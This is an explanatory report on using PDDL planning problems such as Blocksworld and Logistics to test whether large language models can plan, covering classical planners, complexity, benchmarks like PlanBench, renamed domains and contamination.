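# Planning problems in PDDL as a test of reasoning in large language models

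## What is a planning problem, and how does PDDL describe it?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Restacking blocks and routing parcels are standard examples. Researchers describe such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language exact enough for a computer program to check any proposed solution. Specialised planning programs have competed on PDDL problems since 1998. Since 2022, researchers have also given the problems to large language models to test whether they reason their way to a solution or reproduce familiar text. Results range from almost complete failure in the early tests to parity with leading planning programs on one demanding benchmark in 2026.

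A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given an opening text, called the prompt, the model continues it one token at a time, adding each new token to the text it uses to predict the next. A plan from a language model is therefore generated text, just as a poem or a recipe would be. Reasoning models, which became widely available from late 2024, are further trained to write out long intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before giving an answer.

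### States, actions and valid plans

This report concerns classical planning, which assumes that the starting situation is fully known, that the outcome of every action is certain, and that nothing changes unless an action changes it. A state is the set of all facts that hold at one moment, and a fact missing from the set counts as false. In Blocksworld, the best-known family of planning problems, a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table one at a time. A Blocksworld state might contain the facts that block b1 is on block b4, nothing is on b1, and the hand is empty.

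An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, write an action *a* as three sets of facts: pre(*a*) for the preconditions, add(*a*) for the facts it makes true, and del(*a*) for the facts it makes false. Applying *a* in a state *S* gives a new state:

Result(*S*, *a*) = (*S* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*), provided that pre(*a*) ⊆ *S*

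If the current state contains all of an action's preconditions, applying the action adds and deletes the facts listed in its effects and leaves all other facts unchanged. If a precondition is missing, the action has no defined result.

A planning problem consists of the available actions, an initial state *I* and a goal *G*, which is again a set of facts. The goal usually names only a few facts and leaves the rest open, so many different states can satisfy it. A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. Let *S*₀ be the initial state *I*, and let each later state *S*ᵢ be Result(*S*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ). The plan is valid if it meets two conditions:

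1. pre(*a*ᵢ) ⊆ *S*ᵢ₋₁ for every *i* from 1 to *n*: each action is possible when its turn comes.
2. *G* ⊆ *S*ₙ: the final state contains every goal fact.

A validator can check these conditions mechanically by stepping through the plan, updating the state and comparing the last state with the goal. The usual validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox built for the 2002 planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. Their 2004 paper, *VAL*, likewise requires that a plan be executable and that its final state satisfy the goal. VAL removes deleted facts before it puts in the added ones, the reverse of the order in the formula above. The order matters only when an action adds and deletes the same fact, which no Blocksworld action does.

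Formalisms differ in how they treat an impossible action. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) lets any action occur at any time and stipulates that it changes nothing if its preconditions fail, so a sequence with an impossible step can still count as a solution. The plan validator VAL rejects such a sequence. If a language model writes five sensible steps and one illegal one, its plan is therefore invalid.

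### Blocksworld and Logistics in PDDL

A PDDL description has two parts. The domain contains what many problems share, namely the kinds of facts and the available actions. The problem contains the objects, initial state and goal of one particular task. The version of Blocksworld common in tests of language models has five kinds of facts and four actions:

```
(define (domain blocksworld)
  (:requirements :strips)
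  (:predicates (handempty) (holding ?block) (clear ?block)
               (ontable ?block) (on ?block ?lower))

  (:action pick-up
    :parameters (?block)
    :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?block) (clear ?block))
    :effect (and (not (handempty)) (not (ontable ?block))
                 (not (clear ?block)) (holding ?block)))

  (:action put-down
    :parameters (?block)
    :precondition (holding ?block)
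    :effect (and (not (holding ?block)) (handempty)
                 (ontable ?block) (clear ?block)))

  (:action unstack
    :parameters (?block ?lower)
    :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?block) (on ?block ?lower))
    :effect (and (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?block))
                 (not (on ?block ?lower))
                 (holding ?block) (clear ?lower)))

  (:action stack
    :parameters (?block ?lower)
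    :precondition (and (clear ?lower) (holding ?block))
    :effect (and (not (clear ?lower)) (not (holding ?block))
                 (handempty) (clear ?block) (on ?block ?lower))))
```

Names that start with a question mark are variables, which a planner replaces with objects from the problem. A block is clear when nothing is on it and the hand is not holding it. The hand uses pick-up and put-down for a block on the table, and unstack and stack for a block on another block. An effect that begins with "not" marks a fact that the action makes false, so PDDL has no separate delete list.

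In a small example problem with four blocks, b1 is initially on b4, b4 is on b2, and b2 and b3 are on the table. The goal is to have b2 on b1 and b4 on b3.

```
(define (problem four-blocks)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects b1 b2 b3 b4)
  (:init (on b1 b4) (on b4 b2) (ontable b2) (ontable b3)
         (clear b1) (clear b3) (handempty))
  (:goal (and (on b2 b1) (on b4 b3))))
```

A valid plan has six actions. The table gives the complete state after each of them.

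| Action | Facts that hold afterwards |
|---|---|
| (initial state) | on b1 b4, on b4 b2, ontable b2, ontable b3, clear b1, clear b3, handempty |
| unstack b1 b4 | holding b1, on b4 b2, ontable b2, ontable b3, clear b3, clear b4 |
| put-down b1 | on b4 b2, ontable b1, ontable b2, ontable b3, clear b1, clear b3, clear b4, handempty |
| unstack b4 b2 | holding b4, ontable b1, ontable b2, ontable b3, clear b1, clear b2, clear b3 |
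| stack b4 b3 | on b4 b3, ontable b1, ontable b2, ontable b3, clear b1, clear b2, clear b4, handempty |
| pick-up b2 | holding b2, on b4 b3, ontable b1, ontable b3, clear b1, clear b4 |
| stack b2 b1 | on b2 b1, on b4 b3, ontable b1, ontable b3, clear b2, clear b4, handempty |

The last row contains both goal facts, so the plan is valid. Without "put-down b1", the plan fails at its new second step, because unstacking b4 requires an empty hand and the hand still holds b1. If the plan ends after "stack b4 b3", every action is legal, but the plan fails because b2 is not on b1, as the goal requires. No shorter plan exists, because three blocks have to move at least once and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to set it down.

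In Logistics, the other domain that recurs in this literature, trucks carry packages between places in the same city, and aeroplanes carry them between the airports of different cities. The available actions are loading a vehicle, unloading it, driving a truck and flying an aeroplane. Sending one package from an office in one city to an office in another takes nine actions even when every vehicle is already in the right place: load the truck, drive to the airport, unload, load the aeroplane, fly, unload, load the second truck, drive, unload. A planner can always deliver the packages one after another, but a short plan has to move several packages on the same journey, so it matters which packages travel together and in what order the journeys are made.

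### From STRIPS to the planning competitions

The scheme of preconditions, added facts and deleted facts comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described the program in a technical note before they had finished building it, but later work usually cites the journal version, Fikes and Nilsson (1971). They wanted to plan the actions of a robot that moved through rooms and pushed boxes. Cordell Green's earlier system had treated the whole task as proving a theorem, which required special axioms for everything an action left unchanged. If the robot drove across the room, the system had to prove that each box was still where it had been, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes dealt with it by listing the relations each action affects and assuming that all others stay the same.

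The original STRIPS used full logical formulas and a theorem prover to decide whether an action was possible. Later researchers kept the name for a much simpler language, in which states, preconditions and goals are collections of facts. This language is enough to describe Blocksworld.

For decades planning groups used their own notations and test problems, which made comparison difficult. The committee of the first planning competition, chaired by Drew McDermott of Yale, wrote PDDL to fix this. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) describes a language meant to express the "physics" of a domain and to contain no advice on how to solve its problems. For example, a Blocksworld file states when the hand can lift a block, but not that a tower should be cleared from the top. The full language goes well beyond STRIPS. It allows effects that depend on circumstances, as well as conditions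 that apply to all objects of a type. Each domain declares which features a planner must support.

Five planners took part in the competition of June 1998, according to McDermott (2000) in *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition*. Its domains included Logistics and Mystery, a transport problem with limited fuel. The organisers disguised Mystery's predicate names to keep developers from understanding the domain, as Torralba and Croitoru explain in their lecture slides, *Planning Systems and the IPC*. Tests of language models later used renamed domains for a different purpose. Blocksworld was added in 2000. Bacchus (2001) reported in *AIPS 2000 Planning Competition* that the 2000 planners were orders of magnitude faster than those of 1998. The event became the International Planning Competition, and its domains became the field's common test material. Anyone can download them, along with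 programs that generate new problems.

The International Planning Competition distinguishes satisficing planning, where any valid plan is accepted but shorter or lower-cost plans may score higher, from optimal planning, which requires a plan of minimum length or cost. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) lists a track for each, plus an "agile" track that rewards speed. A common measure is coverage, the number of problems in a test set for which a planner finds a valid plan.

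### How a classical planner searches

A classical planner works forward from the initial state, generates the states that each possible action would produce, and continues from those until it reaches one that satisfies the goal. Exploring every state works only for small problems. Four blocks can form 125 states, counting those with a block in the hand. Seven blocks can form 65,990, and ten blocks can form about 59 million even without counting states with a block in the hand. A planner therefore needs a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, so that it can explore promising states first.

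The most influential heuristic ignores delete effects, so once a fact is true, it stays true. In this relaxed problem, the hand can hold a block and still be empty, and a block can be in two places at once. This version is much easier to solve because no action can make a needed fact false. The planner uses the length of a relaxed plan to estimate the length of a real one.

In the four-block problem, a shortest relaxed plan from the initial state is unstack b1 b4, unstack b4 b2, stack b4 b3, pick-up b2, stack b2 b1. It has five actions, while the real plan has six. The relaxed plan omits "put-down b1" because the hand always counts as empty in the relaxed world. The estimate is slightly too low but still useful. Two actions are possible at the start. The estimate is 5 after "unstack b1 b4" and 6 after "pick-up b3", so the planner chooses "unstack b1 b4". It can then put b1 on the table, put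 it back on b4 or stack it on b3. Putting b1 on the table gives an estimate of 4. Putting it back on b4 gives 5, and so does stacking it on b3, which would block the place where b4 has to go. If the planner takes the best-scoring action each time, the estimates fall from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0, and it finds the six-action plan above without taking a wrong step.

Finding the shortest relaxed plan is hard, so planners look for a reasonably short one instead. Hoffmann and Nebel's planner FF, the most successful fully automatic system of the 2000 competition, builds layers of facts reachable in one step, two steps and so on until all the goals appear, then works backwards to collect actions that produce them. They proved that this takes polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An older planner, HSP, estimated the number of actions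 needed for each goal separately and added up the estimates. If two goals each need one action of their own and share a preparatory action, the true distance is 3, but HSP counts the shared action twice and gets 4. FF extracts a relaxed plan, so it counts the shared action once and gets 3.

LAMA, a planner often used as a baseline for language models, combines a variant of FF's heuristic with landmarks. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan. In the four-block problem, "holding b4" is a landmark because every successful plan lifts b4. LAMA favours states reached after achieving many landmarks. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes how the program keeps a separate queue of waiting states for each heuristic and alternates between them, so that one heuristic can help where the other gives poor guidance. LAMA also gives priority to states reached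 by actions that the heuristics mark as useful.

LAMA first searches greedily to find a plan quickly, always expanding the state with the lowest estimated distance to the goal. It then looks for better plans with weighted A\*, which ranks each state by *w* · *h* + *g*, where *h* is the estimated distance to the goal, *g* is the cost so far and *w* is a weight. A large *w* makes the search favour states that seem close to the goal. Each time LAMA finds a better plan, it restarts from the initial state with a smaller *w*, so that cost counts for more. LAMA won the satisficing track in 2008. In Richter and Westphal's own experiments, a search that ignored action costs solved far more problems in some domains than one that took them into account.

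### How hard planning is, and how easy Blocksworld is

Planners like these can still fail, and better design cannot remove the difficulty entirely. Bylander showed that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Theorists generally assume that they are harder than the better-known NP-complete problems.

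One half of his proof shows that limited memory is enough to decide whether a plan exists. With *n* possible facts there are at most 2ⁿ states. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, because the actions between the two visits could be cut, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ actions. Such a plan may be far too long to write down, but a program can test whether it exists by trying every state as a halfway point, then testing each half the same way, and so on. Halving 2ⁿ down to a single step takes about *n* rounds, and the program has to store only one halfway state per round.

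For the other half, Bylander encoded computers as planning problems. Facts record the symbol in each memory cell and the machine's current position and internal state, and three actions carry out one step of the computation. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. Each of these actions needs only two preconditions and two effects, so even simple actions can encode very hard problems. The construction depends on delete effects. If actions have only positive preconditions and only add facts, deciding whether a plan exists takes polynomial time, which is why FF and LAMA can solve their relaxed problems quickly.

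These results concern the worst case over all possible domains. Some domains, including Blocksworld, are far easier. Gupta and Nau (1992) point out in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that any solvable Blocksworld problem can be solved by moving every block to the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. For *m* blocks this takes at most 2*m* moves, or 4*m* actions in the PDDL version above, where each move takes two actions. On the four-block problem the method gives eight actions, two more than necessary, because b4 goes to the table before it goes onto b3.

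Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard even when the goal fixes the position of every block, which means that no known method solves all cases in polynomial time. When Gupta and Nau asked several prominent planning researchers about this case, some thought it obvious that shortest plans were easy to find, and others thought it obvious that they were difficult. The difficulty comes from what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. This was a surprise because researchers had long used Blocksworld to study goals that undo one another, which Gupta and Nau showed a simple procedure can handle.

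Suppose block a is on c and block b is on d, and the goal is to have a on d and b on c. Each block is in the other's way, so one of them must first move to the table. Either choice works if this is the only deadlock, but the choices interact when many deadlocks overlap. In one of Gupta and Nau's examples, moving a certain block to the table resolves three deadlocks at once, more than any other available move. But every plan that includes this move takes at least 16 moves, and the problem can be solved in 15.

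Even a shortest plan is easy to find when a problem has no deadlocks. Gupta and Nau's procedure moves a block whenever the block can go directly to a position that fits the goal, without planning later moves or comparing alternatives. It always finds a shortest plan for problems without deadlocks, and its plans for other problems are at most twice as long as necessary. The four-block problem has no deadlock, so the procedure finds the six-action plan by putting b1 on the table, b4 on b3 and b2 on b1.

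A valid plan in Blocksworld is therefore weak evidence that whoever produced it searched. A person, a program or a language model could produce it with a fixed recipe if it accurately tracked which blocks were clear. The planning competitions have raised the same worry. In *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains*, Helmert (2001) asked whether every planner does well in a domain because the planners are strong or because the task is simple. Hoffmann and Nebel observed that in almost all the benchmark domains at the time, a program could in principle find some plan in polynomial time.

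The small size of test problems adds to the doubt. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, note that tests of language models typically use three to five or three to seven blocks, whereas classical planners handle much more complex problems. With seven blocks, a computer can visit all 65,990 states. Larger problems make the state harder for a solver to track, but in Blocksworld the recipe still works at any size. Evidence of search must come from tasks on which such recipes fail, such as those that require shortest plans where deadlocks overlap, or from domains with no safe intermediate state comparable to having every block separately on the table.

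## How does a planning domain become a test for a language model?

A classical planner reads PDDL files and returns a list of actions. A language model takes in text and produces text, so researchers have to put the problem into a prompt and extract the actions from the answer. The best-known procedure comes from the benchmark described in *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022).

### From a problem file to a verdict

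A generator program first creates a random problem in PDDL, with a set of blocks, an initial state and a goal. A classical planner, Fast Downward, solves it to supply plans for worked examples and the lowest possible cost. A translator then turns the PDDL into English with templates, one phrase for each predicate and action, and gives each block a colour. If b1 is green, b2 blue, b3 pink and b4 yellow, the four-block problem from the previous section reads roughly like this:

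```
Initially, the green block is clear, the pink block is clear,
the hand is empty, the green block is on top of the yellow block,
the yellow block is on top of the blue block, the blue block is
on the table and the pink block is on the table.
My goal is to have the blue block on top of the green block and
the yellow block on top of the pink block.
```

The prompt describes the domain before it states the problem. The description lists the four actions and gives rules in the first person, for instance that "I" can lift only one block at a time. Most prompts also include a similar problem with its plan, to show the expected format. The model then writes its own plan, one action per line, and ends it with a tag.

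A parser turns each line back into PDDL. It either matches the line against the templates or takes the verb as the action and the nouns as the objects, so "put down the green block" becomes (put-down b1). VAL then simulates the plan. An answer counts as wrong if the parser cannot find a plan in it.

Any valid plan passes, even if it is longer than necessary. In one example from Valmeekam and colleagues, VAL accepts a plan in which the language model GPT-4 moves a block that was not in the way and takes six actions where four would do.

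In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) paste the PDDL domain and problem files directly into the prompt instead of describing them in English. They add solved problems from two other domains and a short checklist, which includes a reminder that every action must be applicable when it is executed. The model returns PDDL actions between two tags, and VAL checks them.

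The English and PDDL versions of a problem are not exactly equivalent. In PDDL, the listed effects of "unstack" include the lower block becoming clear. PlanBench's English rules for Blocksworld omit this effect, but a reader can infer it from their definition of a clear block as one that has nothing on top of it and is not in the hand.

### The eight tests in PlanBench

PlanBench started with 600 Blocksworld and 285 Logistics problems. With renamed versions and several kinds of test, these yield about 26,250 prompts. Only the first two tests in the table are full planning problems, while the other six cover simpler abilities that a planner might need.

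| Test | What the prompt contains | Correct answer | Ability it is meant to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | A solved example and a new problem | Any valid plan | Finding a plan at all |
| Optimal planning | The same, with a cost for each action | A valid plan of lowest cost | Finding the best plan, not just one that works |
| Plan verification | Three plans with verdicts, then a new plan | A verdict and, for a bad plan, its fault | Judging a plan without having to find one |
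| Plan execution | A state and a sequence of legal actions | The resulting state | Tracking the effects of actions |
| Replanning | A plan interrupted by an unexpected change | A valid plan from the changed state | Adapting to a new situation |
| Plan reuse | A problem that the first part of an earlier plan solves | A valid plan | Recognising a usable part of an old plan |
| Plan generalisation | A plan written by a program with loops, then a similar problem | A valid plan | Extracting a repeated pattern |
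| Goal reformulation | A solved problem again, with its goal restated | A valid plan | Recognising the same goal in another form |

The execution and verification tests help locate the cause of a failure. A model that cannot predict the result of a few legal actions is unlikely to write a long valid plan. In scoring, one wrong fact makes the whole predicted state wrong. In one published example, GPT-4 correctly lists every fact that holds after the hand lifts a yellow block, but its answer fails because it adds that a blue block is clear when a red one is on top of it.

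A model asked to verify a plan could often be right by guessing "valid" or "invalid". PlanBench therefore requires a model that calls a plan invalid to identify either the first impossible action and at least one of its missing preconditions, or at least one unmet goal. If the four-block plan lacks "put-down b1", a correct answer has to say that the second step is impossible because the hand is not empty. ACPBench, a later benchmark, consists of questions about such component skills.

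To test replanning in Blocksworld, a program carries out part of a plan until the hand holds a block, then puts that block on another clear block and reports the change. After the first action in the four-block problem, the program might put b1 on b3, where b4 has to go. The rest of the old plan no longer works because the hand no longer holds a block to put down.

A high score on goal reformulation is weak evidence of planning, because a model can pass two versions of the test by copying the example plan. That plan remains valid word for word if the restated goal contains the same facts in a different order, or only some of them. In a third version, a complete goal replaces a partial one, and the old plan may leave some of the added facts false. GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT-3 both did worse on this version than on the other two.

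### AutoPlanBench and the choice between English and PDDL

PlanBench needs handwritten templates for every new domain. *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning* (Stein, Fišer and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoPlanBench, which uses a language model to write them instead. The model receives seven fixed examples of translated predicates and writes an English phrase for each predicate in the new domain. For "(at ?obj ?loc)" it might write "{?obj} is at {?loc}". The model then writes phrases for the actions, guided by four more examples. A program checks that each phrase contains all the required variables and requests one revision if any are missing.

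Fixed rules assemble the phrases into a full description, so no precondition or effect can be left out, but the wording can still be wrong. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) found in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* that an early version of AutoPlanBench translated the action "get-pop", which means fetching a soft drink, as getting the population of an object.

A language model also translates the answers back into PDDL before VAL checks them. Stein and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 13 domains, each with one worked example and 20 small test problems. When GPT-4o wrote whole plans without intermediate reasoning, it solved an average over five runs of 13 Blocksworld problems with the automatic descriptions and 15 with PlanBench's handwritten ones. In Logistics, it averaged five with the automatic descriptions and three with the handwritten ones. These small differences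 suggest that automatic translation does not distort the test much.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's performance on the same problems in English and in PDDL, and Stein and colleagues made the same comparison with GPT-4o.

| Model and task | Solved from English | Solved from PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Blocksworld, one worked example | 206 of 600 | 75 of 600 |
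| GPT-4, Blocksworld, no example | 210 of 600 | 106 of 600 |
| GPT-4, Logistics, one worked example | 28 of 200 | 28 of 200 |
| GPT-4, Logistics, no example | 15 of 200 | 11 of 200 |
| GPT-4o, 13 domains, whole plan at once | 100 of 260 | 106 of 260 |
| GPT-4o, 13 domains, one action at a time | 174 of 260 | 156 of 260 |

GPT-4 did much better in Blocksworld when the problems were written in English instead of PDDL, but the format made little or no difference in Logistics. Across the 13 domains, GPT-4o did slightly better with PDDL when it had to write the whole plan. Bohnet and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the two formats gave similar results when the prompt contained several examples. The large gap in the first two rows therefore does not show that language models generally plan better in English.

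The quality of the English also affects the results. Stein and colleagues tried crude templates that turned a predicate into "are in relation 'at'" and an action into "apply the action 'drive-truck'". GPT-4o wrote valid plans for 75 of the 260 problems with these prompts and for 100 with the more natural descriptions, though the logic was the same.

### Renamed domains

Words such as "stack" and "truck" let a model draw on knowledge that is not in the PDDL file. A model trained on many descriptions of stacked objects might produce a plausible plan without using the stated rules. Renaming the actions and objects is meant to remove this help.

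In Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", unstacking "feast" and stacking "overcome". The predicate for a block on the table becomes "planet", a clear block "province", an empty hand "harmony" and a held block "pain". If one block is on another, it "craves" the other. With objects a to d in place of b1 to b4, the four-block problem looks like this:

```
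Initially: harmony, province object a, province object c,
planet object b, planet object c, object a craves object d,
object d craves object b.
My goal: object b craves object a, object d craves object c.
```

The six-action plan keeps its structure in all three vocabularies.

| PDDL | English | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| unstack b1 b4 | unstack the green block from on top of the yellow block | feast object a from object d |
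| put-down b1 | put down the green block | succumb object a |
| unstack b4 b2 | unstack the yellow block from on top of the blue block | feast object d from object b |
| stack b4 b3 | stack the yellow block on top of the pink block | overcome object d from object c |
| pick-up b2 | pick up the blue block | attack object b |
| stack b2 b1 | stack the blue block on top of the green block | overcome object b from object a |

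Valmeekam and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that the idea comes from the disguised domains of the 1998 planning competition, which McDermott included to check that the planners were domain-independent. The disguise may have covered more than the predicates, since *AIPS Competitions* describes meaningless names for objects and operators (actions).

Tests of language models vary in how much they rename. Mystery Blocksworld uses misleading words for actions and predicates but leaves the objects with neutral labels. PlanBench also has a version with random strings of letters and digits. Stein and colleagues replaced the names in Blocksworld with numbered ones such as "action1" and "predicate1", and GPT-4o then solved none of the problems. Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of actions, predicates and objects with random strings. Any name left unchanged can reveal the domain. If only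 the predicates change, the actions are still called "stack" and "unstack". In Logistics, an object called "truck1" would be a clue even if every action and predicate had a random name.

None of these changes affects a classical planner, which uses names only to tell whether two symbols are the same. Let ρ be a renaming that gives every old name its own new name. For any state *S* and any action *a* that is possible in it,

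Result(ρ(*S*), ρ(*a*)) = ρ(Result(*S*, *a*))

The renamed action is possible in the renamed state exactly when the original action is possible in the original state, and its result is the original result with the names changed. Applying this to each step shows that a renamed plan is valid exactly when the original is. Relaxed plans also keep their lengths, so the heuristic estimate is 5 after "feast object a from object d", just as it was after "unstack b1 b4". Renaming can at most change the order in which a planner that breaks ties alphabetically explores equally good states.

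Renaming tests are harder to interpret for a language model. PlanBench's ordinary and mystery prompts differ in more than vocabulary. The ordinary prompt gives informal rules, while the mystery prompt lists the facts that each action requires, makes true and makes false. Researchers can avoid this difference by using PDDL for both versions. Katz and colleagues object more generally that meaningless or misleading names may confuse a language model, so renamed domains may not reliably measure its ability to plan.

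Success is more informative because it shows that the model did not need the familiar names, but the model may still have relied on memory. Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning traces of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that it consistently recognised four of their eight domains, including Blocksworld, from structure alone. A model that recognises Blocksworld can apply any method it knows for solving it.

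### Choices that change the score

A worked example in the prompt can raise or lower a model's score. In the table above, one example nearly doubled GPT-4's score on Logistics in English, but in Blocksworld GPT-4 did better without one, especially in PDDL. An example from the same domain can also give the model a pattern to imitate. InstructGPT-3's accuracy fell when Valmeekam and colleagues retested it on problems it had solved, using a different example plan in the prompt. Corrêa and colleagues reduce this risk by using examples from other domains, whose plans show the format but use different actions.

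Examples can also contain mistakes. In the Logistics prompt that Valmeekam and colleagues print for optimal planning, each flight takes five minutes and each loading or unloading takes one. The example plan has two flights, one loading and one unloading, so it takes 12 minutes, but the prompt gives the total as four minutes, which is the number of actions.

The number of attempts matters just as much. In their 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds of VAL's error reports on 50 Blocksworld problems it had failed, and it then solved 41 of them. This result reflects the combined performance of GPT-4 and VAL, because VAL found the errors. The one-action-at-a-time results in the earlier table also involve outside help, since a simulator reports why an action is impossible and the model can try again. A model that writes the whole plan at once gets no such feedback.

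On long problems, a model can also run out of output tokens before it writes the plan. The problem then counts as unsolved, even if the model would have solved it with a higher limit. Corrêa and colleagues gave each model one attempt per problem and kept the provider's default limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning sometimes reached its maximum of 65,536 tokens.

Early and recent tests differ most in the size of their problems. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have three to five blocks, and their shortest plans have at most 16 actions. Five blocks can form only 866 states, counting those with a block in the hand. Corrêa and colleagues used problems with up to 477 blocks, and LAMA's longest plan for them had 1,194 actions. Putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks takes at most 16 actions for five blocks, but up to 1,904 for 477.

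Gemini 3.1 Pro often used this recipe, so even the bigger problems do not force a model to search. Corrêa and colleagues' other domains are difficult in a different way. In Sokoban, for example, an agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the goal unreachable.

The number of objects can also make a test look harder than it is. Katz and colleagues give the example of a test with up to 20 blocks but a limit of ten actions per plan. Each move takes two actions, so a plan can move at most five blocks, however many are on the table.

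### Contamination and the proposed standards

Contamination means test problems or their solutions were in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Planning benchmarks are especially prone to contamination because competition problems, and often their solutions, have been public for years.

Checking for contamination is difficult. A common method, n-gram matching, looks for word sequences that occur in both the test and the training text. Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu report in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* that, by this measure, the English descriptions of about 100 PDDL domains in the Text2World benchmark showed little contamination. Katz and colleagues, however, cite the same benchmark's contamination study as evidence that leading models had memorised the PDDL itself. A newly written description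 can therefore still refer to a domain the model knows.

Researchers usually generate new problems so that a model cannot recall their exact solutions from training. Corrêa and colleagues created 45 for each of their eight domains, using the same size ranges as the 2023 planning competition. The model may still have seen the domains themselves in training.

When problems are small, a generator may produce the same one twice under different block names. Five blocks can form seven sets of tower heights, and five named blocks can be arranged in 501 ways. If the goal fixes every block's position, there are at most 7 × 501 = 3,507 five-block problems that differ in more than names. A random split between training and test problems can therefore put the same problem, with its blocks renamed, in both sets. Katz and colleagues recommend splitting by plan length or number of objects instead, and checking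 that the test problems are harder.

This advice is part of a wider set of standards. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025) first published them as a preprint, in response to studies that repeated mistakes the planning community had already learned to avoid. They ask researchers to:

- define exactly which planning problem they are testing, for example satisficing or optimal planning;
- check plans with an independent validator rather than with another language model;
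- compare against strong planners that solve the same kind of problem;
- use varied domains, new problems and increasing difficulty;
- report time, memory, model calls, retries and tools.

The 2026 version also answers the objection that guarantees matter little in practice, since a model can keep proposing plans until a validator accepts one. Katz and colleagues reply that this works only if the model proposes valid plans reasonably often. In many domains valid plans become extremely rare as plans get longer, so the number of attempts needed can become impractically large. Another objection is that contamination is unavoidable and researchers should use harder, more realistic tests instead. Katz and colleagues agree that tests must withstand memorisation, but warn that realistic tests often combine language understanding, tool use and planning in a single score.

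Coverage also ignores plan quality. The planning competition's satisficing score gives each solved problem *c*\*/*c*, where *c* is the cost of the plan and *c*\* is the lowest cost known. GPT-4's six-action plan for the problem that can be solved in four actions would score 4/6, or about 0.67, whereas coverage gives it a full point.

PlanBench meets some of these standards. It generates problems automatically and uses VAL, but it began with only two domains and small problems, and its fixed problem set has been public for years. Its optimal-planning test also conflicts with a recommendation by Katz and colleagues, who consider it meaningless to count how often a planner finds an optimal plan if it doesn't guarantee one. That rule is fair for comparing planners, but the count can still be useful for a language model. A classical planner can establish the optimum for five blocks, and the result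 shows whether the model does more than follow a procedure that wastes steps.

Corrêa and colleagues designed their study around the proposed standards. They used new problems, checked plans with VAL, and compared the language models with competition-winning planners. They could not give the planners and the models the same resources. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem on a single processor core, while the models ran on large clusters of graphics processors. The comparison of coverage is sound, but it does not measure efficiency, and they estimate that the models used orders of magnitude more energy than the planners.

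## Why might a system that generates text be unable to plan?

A classical planner such as LAMA stores states explicitly and keeps queues of alternatives it can return to. A language model has neither feature built in, and it cannot delete what it has written. Researchers have given several reasons why it might be unable to plan: its reliance on stored text, the build-up of small errors, the way it is trained, and the limited computation behind each token. Most of these arguments were developed before reasoning models became common, and the replies depend largely on what changes when a model writes out long reasoning before its answer.

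### Recalling plans instead of making them

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that language models do approximate retrieval. A model has processed a vast number of plans in training, and when it receives a new problem, it produces text that resembles them, with the names and details adjusted. On this view, it does not work out which facts hold after each action or compare alternative courses of action.

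Kambhampati and colleagues divide planning into knowing the domain and assembling that knowledge into a plan whose steps do not interfere with each other. They grant that language models hold much domain knowledge, but deny that the models can assemble it into such a plan. In the four-block problem, a model might correctly state the rule that the hand must lift a block before stacking it, but still leave out "put-down b1" because a plan without that step looks just as plausible. In their experiments, models guessed executable plans more often when the rules were relaxed so that actions no longer interfered.

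If a language model only retrieves from its training text, three results should follow. First, changing the names in a problem should lower accuracy, because retrieval depends on familiar words. Consistent with this, Stein and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved no Blocksworld problems once the names were replaced by numbered ones. Second, accuracy should fall as problems grow, since no body of text contains plans for more than a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements. Third, checking a plan should be no easier for the model than producing one. Checking is far easier for an ordinary program, but Kambhampati and colleagues point out that the difficulty of a task is irrelevant to a system that only retrieves. Unless the training text contains many corrections as well as correct plans, there is no reason to expect a model's criticism of its own plan to be accurate.

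Other explanations predict some of the same failures. A model that does track states could still make mistakes more often on longer plans, and meaningless names may simply confuse a model, as Katz and colleagues object. The argument also leaves open what counts as retrieval. A model might have stored the recipe of first putting every block on the table. If it applies this recipe correctly to a newly generated problem with hundreds of blocks, it has recalled a method but cannot have recalled the plan. Such a result would refute the claim that models only recall plans. If retrieval also covers general methods, much of what human experts do is retrieval too.

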